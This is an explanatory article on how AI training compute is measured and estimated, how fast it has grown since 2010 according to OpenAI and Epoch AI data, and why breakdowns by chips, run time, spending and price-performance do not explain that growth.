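# Why AI training compute grows, and what a law of its growth would have to explain

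## What is training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it as the standard measure of a model's scale, and lawmakers have begun to use it too. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Training compute has grown by about 4.4 times a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. There is no accepted theory of why it grows at that rate or what would end the growth.

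### What happens in a training run

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. The result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares to knobs. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four tokens make about three English words.

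During a training run, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts each token from the tokens before it, a step called the forward pass. The training program then compares each prediction with the actual token and calculates an error, called the loss. In the backward pass, it calculates how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then slightly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to more text. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

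Each addition or multiplication in the process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" refers to the format in which chips store numbers). FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Older papers also use the petaflops-day, which is the work that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, or roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, and some software counts the pair as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the rulebook for its database, counts it as two, which matches the way manufacturers state the speed of their chips.

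### Chips, clusters and the compute stock

The common yardstick for chip speed is the H100, a processor that Nvidia sold in large numbers in 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. The usual rules for counting compute ignore this difference. In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore get up to twice the training compute from the same chips in the same time.

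No large run reaches peak speed, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a wider range of 20–60%.

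A frontier model needs thousands of chips working together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing hardware that can be viewed as a single system. In AI, the chips in a cluster usually sit close together in one data centre, because communication over distance takes time. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's AI company built in Memphis, reached a capacity of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

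Clusters contain different kinds of chip, so analysts convert their capacity to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100. To do this, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak speeds come from datasheets, and real performance can differ.

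The compute stock of a company, or of the world, is the total of all its AI chips in operation. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the world stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Figures for the world stock come mostly from chip sales, and some delivered chips are not yet running.

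A company's stock of chips is a capacity and training compute is an amount of work, so neither determines the other. A company can double its stock and leave its largest training run unchanged, for instance by using all the new chips to serve customers. It can also make the run larger without buying any chips, by training for longer.

### Two ways to estimate it

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders mostly have to estimate it. One method starts from the model. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because at each layer of the network the program has to calculate two things, the effect of the layer's parameters on the error and the effect of the layer's inputs, and each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass. The total is 6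 FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Researchers approximate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters and was trained on about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which activate only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule's N must count only the active parameters. The rule omits some of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, and this computation grows with the length of the text. In practice the omission has been small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found a gap of about 6% between the simple rule (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and a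 detailed count (4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation × time

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-3, which the same cluster could train in a little over two hours.

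When a developer has disclosed enough, each method can be used to check the other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a leading run. Across the 23 models for which they could do both calculations, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

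Secrecy causes much larger errors than the formulas do. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by confidence. It expects its most confident estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, the middle grade within a factor of 10, and the most speculative within a factor of about 31. GPT-4 is in the most speculative grade because the information about its hardware and training time is second-hand.

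### Which computing counts

An AI company uses its chips for several kinds of work, and only some of it counts as training here. Pretraining is the long run described above, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then shapes the model for use. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the parameters shift to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers also run experiments to find out which designs and data work, and once a model is on sale, the company runs it to answer users, which is called inference.

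Training compute is the computation used to pretrain and post-train one model, including reinforcement learning. It excludes experiments and running the model for users. The European Commission (2025) uses much the same definition in its guidelines to the AI Act, which exclude computation that improves a model only through what people learn from the results, such as exploratory research.

Training compute leaves out most of the computing that AI companies use for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on research computing with the likely cost of the training runs behind their released models. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more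 often, so the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher. Research computing also excludes serving users, which took about half of all OpenAI's computing in 2025. A company's largest training run could therefore grow faster than its compute stock for years by taking a bigger share of it.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide what counts as training compute. Producing the model's attempts can take most of the compute, and the 6ND rule misses much of this because it counts only the tokens that the model learns from. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind trained entirely on games against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing a single move during training took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and learning from that move took only about 10¹¹. They count both, but they would not count the compute used to generate synthetic text that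 a developer could reuse for other models. The European Commission does count that compute if the text is not publicly accessible, including the compute for any samples the developer throws away.

Until recently, including training done after pretraining hardly changed the totals. Erben and colleagues guess that fine-tuning added about 1% to the pretraining compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, they cite a post-training share of about 20%. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning in a separate column, so its main series is closer to pretraining compute than to the total compute used to produce a finished model.

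### Two things called scaling laws

Researchers normally use "scaling law" to mean a neural scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its compute. The phrase can be misread as a law about how fast AI scales up. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first well-known set for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found power laws, in which multiplying an input by a fixed factor always cuts the error by the same percentage. Their exponent for data was 0.095, so ten times the data lowers the error by about a fifth, provided nothing else holds the model back.

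The version in widest use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model named Chinchilla. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives it in this form:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, which shrinks as N grows, and the third is the penalty for having too little data, which shrinks as D grows. Increasing N does not reduce the third term, so a huge model trained on little data will still have a high error. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the curve to many training runs.

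Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula so they could work out how a developer with a fixed compute budget, C, should split it between parameters and tokens to get the lowest error. Since C ≈ 6ND, more parameters mean fewer tokens. If α and β are about equal, as their results imply, both should grow in the same proportion, so a hundred times the compute should go into about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

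It is uncertain how well such a formula holds outside the range of the experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes scaling laws as local empirical models and warns against reading them as universal theorems. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla form in particular often fits worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support.

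A neural scaling law takes training compute, C, as an input, so even a perfect one would not explain why training compute grows. The formula contains no dates, prices or budgets. Someone who knew all five constants could calculate the error of a 10²⁸ FLOP model, but not whether or when anyone will train one. A compute-growth law would have to derive training compute from the factors that make developers spend more and those that limit them. Some economic models include a neural scaling law, but they must add an assumption about the value of lower error.

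### Growth factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Writers express the growth rate of training compute as a growth factor, a doubling time, or orders of magnitude per year. The growth factor is the multiple by which compute rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a rise from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP is three orders of magnitude. Logarithms convert between these measures. For example, growth of 5 times a year equals log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7, orders of magnitude a year, and the doubling time is 12 × log 2 ÷ log 5, or about 5.2 months.

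Growth rates are more reliable than the compute estimates behind them. Overstating every model's training compute by 40% leaves the growth factor unchanged, but an error that changes over time distorts it. Suppose, for illustration, that post-training rose from 1% to half of all training compute in four years. If an analyst counted only pretraining and found that it grew by a factor of 5 a year, the true factor for all training compute would be about 5.9.

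## How fast has training compute grown?

Since 2020 the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. Researchers have been measuring the trend since 2018, and their estimates have ranged from a doubling every 3.4 months to a doubling every two years or more. The estimates differ mainly because the researchers counted different models.

### OpenAI's estimate of 2018

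OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", covers 15 systems. The company picked systems that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate how much. It counted the operations in each model where it could and otherwise estimated compute from the hardware, usually assuming 33% utilisation. For AlexNet, an image classifier that the University of Toronto published in 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflops-days.

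The best-fitting line doubled every 3.43 months, according to the chart's original caption, as reproduced by the forecasting project AI Impacts. That is about an 11-fold increase each year. According to OpenAI, AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute in 2017 as AlexNet did in 2012.

OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true values, and errors of that size hardly matter over a 300,000-fold range. The choice of the last system matters much more. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about 1,400 times AlexNet's total, probably because the new figure leaves out the games the system played against itself. OpenAI's rate was still about right for the largest systems of those years. Epoch AI lists Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 14,000 times AlexNet's total after four years, or growth of 11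 times a year.

The rate did not last. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model of May 2020 would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found that the largest, GPT-3, had used only 1.5 times as much. He concluded that growth had stalled.

### Three eras

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues attributed both results to small samples. They collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted separate trends to different periods.

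For the 19 systems before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, with an uncertainty interval of 17 to 29 months. It grew about 1.5 times a year, close to the rate of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. OpenAI had found a similar rate in an addendum with data going back to 1959. Booms and slumps in AI funding over those decades had little visible effect on the compute that researchers used.

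From 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled every 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) across 98 systems, growing by a factor of about 4.4 a year. The growth rate changed with the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The change has no clear starting date. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump in compute at the transition, and starting the new era in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changed their results.

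Their third era is less secure. From late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, they saw a separate group of very large models from big companies that used two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the rest. Compute within this group doubled only every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1), growing about 2.3-fold a year. But the group contained only 16 models in the main analysis. The researchers picked them by intuition, then found a statistical cut-off to justify the choice, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. Among record-setting models alone, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

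The two groups do help explain the earlier disagreement. A line drawn from ordinary systems in 2012 to giant ones in 2017 is much steeper than a line that starts with giant systems.

### Four to five times a year

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 notable models released since 2010. A model counts as notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important, or is widely used. Epoch AI also looked separately at frontier models, which it defines as those in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. Its main results were as follows.

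| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Top 10 at release | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top 10 at release, after a slowdown | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top 10 language models, after a slowdown | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
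| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1 |
| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1 |

The growth factor since 2010 stays between 5.2 and 5.4 whether the frontier is defined as the top 5 models, the top 20, or any number in between.

The growth rate depends more on the kind of model. Training compute for language models grew an average of 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024 because they started far below the largest systems in other fields, such as game-playing. They caught up around the time of GPT-3, in mid-2020, and their compute then grew more slowly, at the same rate as that of the largest models overall. If that rate is fivefold a year, extending the 9.5-fold rate for another five years would overestimate training compute by a factor of about 25.

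### Has the rate changed?

Epoch AI fitted four curves to each sample. The first had a constant growth rate, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The second was a line with one kink, and the third could also jump at the kink. The fourth was a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising. Epoch AI compared them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters. Statisticians usually treat a gap of more than 10 as strong evidence for the curve with the lower score.

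For all notable models, constant growth had the best (lowest) score, at 1,352. The hyperbolic curve scored 1,355, the kinked line 1,358 and the line with a jump 1,361. These gaps are small, and when Epoch AI redrew the sample at random 1,000 times, the kinked line beat constant growth in 42% of the draws, so the data cannot rule out an acceleration.

The result was clearer for the top 10 models. Constant growth scored 222 and the kinked line 202 (lower is better), and the kinked line did better in all 1,000 draws. The hyperbolic curve did much worse, at 262. For the top 10 language models, constant growth scored 151 and the kinked line 136, and the kinked line did better in 98% of the draws.

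There is strong evidence that growth at the frontier slowed, but the date and size of the slowdown are less certain. Epoch AI's interval for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. The estimated size depends partly on whether two Go-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are included. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulated games. With them included, the kinked line gives growth of only 3.3 times a year since 2018, while the line with a jump, which fits that sample better, gives 4.4. Including them would matter less now, because Epoch AI has since cut its figures for both systems to below 10²¹ FLOP, and neither stands out any more.

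Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, had also found a slowdown after about 2017, with a different definition of the frontier. But he used Epoch AI's data, so his result is not independent confirmation.

### Would the trend have predicted GPT-4?

Epoch AI also checked its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5 times gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, took 2 × 10²⁵. For December 2023 the projections are 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra is 5 × 10²⁵.

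The data behind the two growth rates already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which weakens this test. A forecaster in June 2020 would have measured growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for the top 10. From those rates, they would have predicted between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a range that contains the right answer but spans a factor of almost nine.

Later models are a fairer test of the two lines from GPT-3. The lines reach about 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is closer to the line for slower growth.

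### The present figure and the largest known run

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in training compute for language models in the top 5 at 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. The total increase has been about 10,000-fold. Because growth compounds, the total is sensitive to the annual rate. In the 5.7 years that fivefold annual growth takes to reach 10,000-fold, fourfold growth reaches about 2,800-fold and sixfold growth about 28,000-fold.

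Epoch AI's headline figure for the growth of training compute is 4.4 times a year. The accompanying regression table gives 4.7 times a year (4.3 to 5.2) for all notable models since 2010, based on 428 models.

Grok 4 is still the largest known training run. The two trend lines from GPT-3 reach about 3 × 10²⁷ and 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2026, roughly 6 and 24 times Grok 4's compute. Either some company has trained a much larger model whose compute outsiders cannot estimate, or the largest training runs have fallen below the trend.

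A long wait for a new record would not be unusual. On Epoch AI's list, Gemini Ultra held the record for 14 months, until Grok 3 used seven times as much compute in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, expected in autumn 2025 that no pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If he was right and post-training did not make up the difference, the largest models of 2026 are below both lines.

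We have only guesses about the training compute of the newest models. An online post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, took 10 to 25 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, or perhaps a bit more. That would be roughly 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not counting a large amount of reinforcement learning. The estimate is based on the size of the clusters available at the time, not on company disclosures about the two models. Even less information is public about the leading models of 2026.

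### How much does missing disclosure matter?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Outsiders need these numbers to calculate training compute. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI lists computing resources among the major gaps in disclosure.

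The effect is visible in a list of 33 models that Epoch AI believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Eight of them, all from OpenAI or Google, have no compute figure. For some others, only benchmark scores are public, so Epoch AI estimated their compute using curves that relate compute to benchmark scores, fitted to models with known compute. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

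The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI therefore did not use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models used to draw the curves. Epoch AI also excludes reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and may not follow the same curves.

Even the published estimates of a model's training compute differ between lists. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP here and 2.1 × 10²⁶ on Epoch AI's longer list of notable models. Grok 3 is listed at 4.6 × 10²⁶ here and 3.5 × 10²⁶ on the longer list.

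Errors in these estimates distort growth rates more over short periods than over long ones. Suppose that every estimate for the top models of 2026 were wrong by a factor of 3 in the same direction. Over the six years since 2020, a measured growth factor of 5 per year would really be 4.2 or 6.0, which is about the interval that Epoch AI already gives. Over the single year from 2025 to 2026, it would really be 1.7 or 15. The long-run average is therefore still usable, but the series can no longer show whether growth has sped up or slowed down since early 2025. It may have changed, since GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, as Transformer reports from Epoch AI's estimates.

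Missing disclosure also makes forecasts harder to check. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The projection assumed that the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. By September 2025, Epoch AI's list of notable models included three above that threshold: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. A low count in 2027 could mean that growth slowed, or only that companies stopped disclosing enough information.

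### The same data can give 48-fold or 1.35-fold growth

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how countries compete over AI. To estimate the growth of training compute, it uses the median training compute of Epoch AI's notable models for each year from 2023 to 2025. This median rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The means and maximums, listed in the supplement, changed quite differently.

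| Training compute (FLOP) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth to 2024 | Growth to 2025 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 48× | 1.35× | 8.0× |
| Mean | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0× | 6.5× | 4.4× |
| Maximum | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.8× | 13× | 3.2× |
| Models in sample | 65 | 48 | 37 | | | |

Clancy and Naugle attribute the 48-fold jump to the arrival of large language models. A change in the sample probably explains much of it, because the median rises when small specialised models drop out, even if nobody trains anything larger. The smallest model of 2023 used 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which matches the figure for PeptideBERT, a small protein model, on Epoch AI's list. The smallest of 2024 used 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 12,000 times as much.

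The share of notable models with a compute estimate also fell, from about 55% for 2023 to 39% for 2025. These percentages use Stanford HAI's counts of 119 notable models for 2023 and 95 for 2025, which are based on a database snapshot from the same week. Companies that keep their compute secret train many of the largest models, so the 2025 median may well be too low.

Clancy and Naugle excluded the year of 48-fold growth and adopted 1.35 as their annual growth factor, but warned that their figures might be too low. Over five years, growth of 1.35 times a year multiplies compute by about 4.5, while growth of 5 times a year multiplies it by more than 3,000. A median over notable models is the wrong statistic for a question about the largest training runs, and two or three years is too short a period for any of the three figures.

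### What needs explaining

A theory of compute growth has to explain why training compute now grows by a factor of four to five a year, when it grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year for half a century before 2010. It also has to explain why the recent rate has been so steady. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute rose about 1,600-fold, an average of 4.2 times a year, the same rate Epoch AI found for the top 10 models between 2018 and 2024. Growth is steady only over several years, because individual records come in large jumps.

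The theory should also fit the breaks, though some are better established than others. The acceleration around 2010 is the clearest, because the growth rates before and after it are far apart and OpenAI found the same change in its own data, dating it to 2012. The slowdown around 2018 is well supported for the top 10, but it could have come a year or more earlier or later. Epoch AI suggests that developers had until then been catching up with hardware they already had, but it is not confident in this explanation.

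The 2020 break differs in that it appears among language models. Epoch AI's fits do not place a break there for the frontier as a whole, though each fit allowed only one. The break probably occurred because language models had caught up with the largest systems in other fields. A law of growth would still have to explain why developers could scale language models up more than tenfold a year until then, and only about fivefold a year afterwards.

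## Why is a breakdown of the growth not an explanation?

Training compute is the product of several quantities, such as the number of chips and the speed of each one, so analysts can split its growth into the growth of each quantity. There are at least three ways to do this, all arithmetically correct, but none shows how fast training compute would have grown if chips had improved more slowly, because companies might then have bought a different number of chips or trained for a different length of time.

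### Chips, speed and time

Epoch AI broke down the growth since 2018 for models in the top 10 by training compute. It fitted an exponential trend to each of three factors.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

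The shares come from logarithms because the three growth factors multiply. Yearly increases of 41%, 69% and 53% together raise training compute 3.65-fold, which is an increase of 265%, not the 163% that adding them would give. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of the growth factors are 0.344, 0.525 and 0.425, which add up to 1.294. Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by that sum, so the share for the number of chips is 0.525 ÷ 1.294, or about 41%.

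The product of 3.65 is lower than the 4.17-fold annual growth (3.74 to 4.62) that Epoch AI measured directly. The two differ because some developers disclose how many chips they used but not for how long, so each trend is based on a different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model and fitted a trend to the products, it got 4.27, which does not differ significantly from the direct measurement. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1 times a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had an estimate.

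The shares shift somewhat with the choice of models. Among the top 5, the number of chips accounts for about 48% of the growth.

Data on the machines show a similar pattern. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast each year from 2019 to 2025, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year. The speed of company-owned systems grew faster, by 2.7 times a year. Multiplying 2.7 by the 1.53-fold yearly growth in training time gives 4.1, close to the measured growth in training compute.

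### Spending and price-performance

Training compute also equals the money spent on a run multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, training compute grows by a factor of 3.5 × 1.4 = 4.9 a year, which matches the roughly fivefold annual growth since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 79% of the growth and cheaper computing for 21%.

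Outsiders usually have to estimate the cost of a run too. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, started from the purchase price of the chips and added the cost of servers and networking. A company still has its chips when a run ends, so the researchers charged each run only for the value the hardware lost during it. They assumed that old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve, about 28% a year. At that rate, a 100-day run uses up between 8% and 9% of the hardware's value. With electricity added, the total for GPT-4 came to $40 million, although the hardware had cost about $800 million.

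On this measure, the cost of a top 10 training run grew 2.4-fold a year (2.0 to 2.9) between 2016 and the end of 2023. Costs estimated from cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. Neither estimate includes staff costs, which made up 29–49% of the total cost of developing the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

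Their price-performance figure was 1.38 times a year. Multiplying it by the 2.4-fold annual growth in costs gives only 3.3, well short of the growth in training compute. Part of the gap may arise because the 1.38 describes calculations with 32-bit numbers and leaves out the gains from switching to less precise ones. The costs of Google's TPUs are also uncertain because Google did not sell them. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year, and the product rises to about 4.1.

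The money breakdown is also partly circular. When a run's chip-hours were unknown, Cottier and colleagues could calculate them from its training compute and the speed of its chips. A cost estimated this way already depends on the training compute, so multiplying it by price-performance mostly gives back the original compute figure.

Price-performance has improved unevenly. Epoch AI added up the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divided it by the money spent on them. Since 2023 this ratio has grown by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Newer chips cost more, but their performance has risen more than their price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times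 the performance.

### A company's stock and the share for one run

A breakdown can also start from everything a company has:

training compute = compute stock × share given to the run × length of the run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of AI chips grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold each year. For the compute used in its largest training run to grow fivefold a year, the share of the chips used in that run multiplied by the run's length would have to grow by a factor of 1.25 a year. The share cannot exceed 100%, and a run cannot get longer indefinitely.

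By a rough estimate, only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to final runs, and most of the rest went to experiments and other research. The total, about $5 billion, comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The cost of the final runs is Epoch AI's own estimate. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. A cluster of that size would be 10–26% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024, and a larger share of those it had during the run.

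It is unclear whether the share given to final runs has been rising or falling. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the final run is almost half the total. They based this on models such as GPT-3 and counted only the work towards a single model. OpenAI's $5 billion covers all its research, so the two figures do not show that the share fell from a half to a tenth.

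### What if chips had improved more slowly?

In Epoch AI's first breakdown, faster chips account for 27% of the growth. Without them, training compute would have grown 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6 times a year only if companies had still bought as many chips and trained for as long as they did.

If chips had been slower, companies might well have acted differently. A company that needed a certain amount of compute to keep up with a rival could have bought more chips or trained for longer, while one with a fixed budget would have had to accept a smaller run. If the weaker models had then disappointed investors, budgets would have shrunk too, and training compute would have fallen by more than the slower chips alone would have caused.

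The money breakdown makes the question more precise. If chips had improved more slowly, would companies have spent more on training or less? The answer depends on the price elasticity of demand for compute, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. In the simplest model,

C = D × p^(−ε)

where C is the compute that companies buy, p is the price of an operation, ε is the elasticity, and D stands for everything else that affects demand, such as expected profits. Spending, S, is price times quantity:

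S = p × C = D × p^(1−ε)

A lower price raises spending if ε is greater than 1, reduces it if ε is less than 1, and leaves it unchanged if ε equals 1.

Suppose spending grew 3.5-fold a year while price-performance grew 1.4-fold. The table gives the result if price-performance had grown only 1.2-fold and D had grown as it did.

| Elasticity | Growth in spending per year | Growth in training compute per year | Training compute after five years, relative to the actual trend |
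|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1× | 4.9× | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.8× | 4.5× | 68% |
| 1 | 3.5× | 4.2× | 46% |
| 2 | 3.0× | 3.6× | 21% |

Every row fits the same history, so the growth rates of spending and price-performance cannot show which row is right.

The closest evidence on the elasticity comes from the market for tokens, which AI companies sell to software developers. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same model there, and their prices change from day to day. The researchers' preliminary estimates of the elasticity were just above 1. But some of that response is probably customers switching between sellers of the same model, so demand in the whole market should be less elastic.

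*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic, although total use of some cheap, fast models rose sharply. According to Fortune (2026), Ara Khazarian, chief economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, similarly says that cheaper tokens have not caused a surge in demand for the best models.

These studies cover customers buying tokens, mostly over short periods. A developer planning a training run may respond quite differently to the price of chips, especially over several years. The studies are therefore weak evidence about the elasticity of developers' demand for chips.

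Demand also affects the price. In 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI, which were rapidly adding capacity, as the most likely cause. An analyst who compared only prices and purchases in that period would see both rising, and might conclude that companies want more chips when chips cost more.

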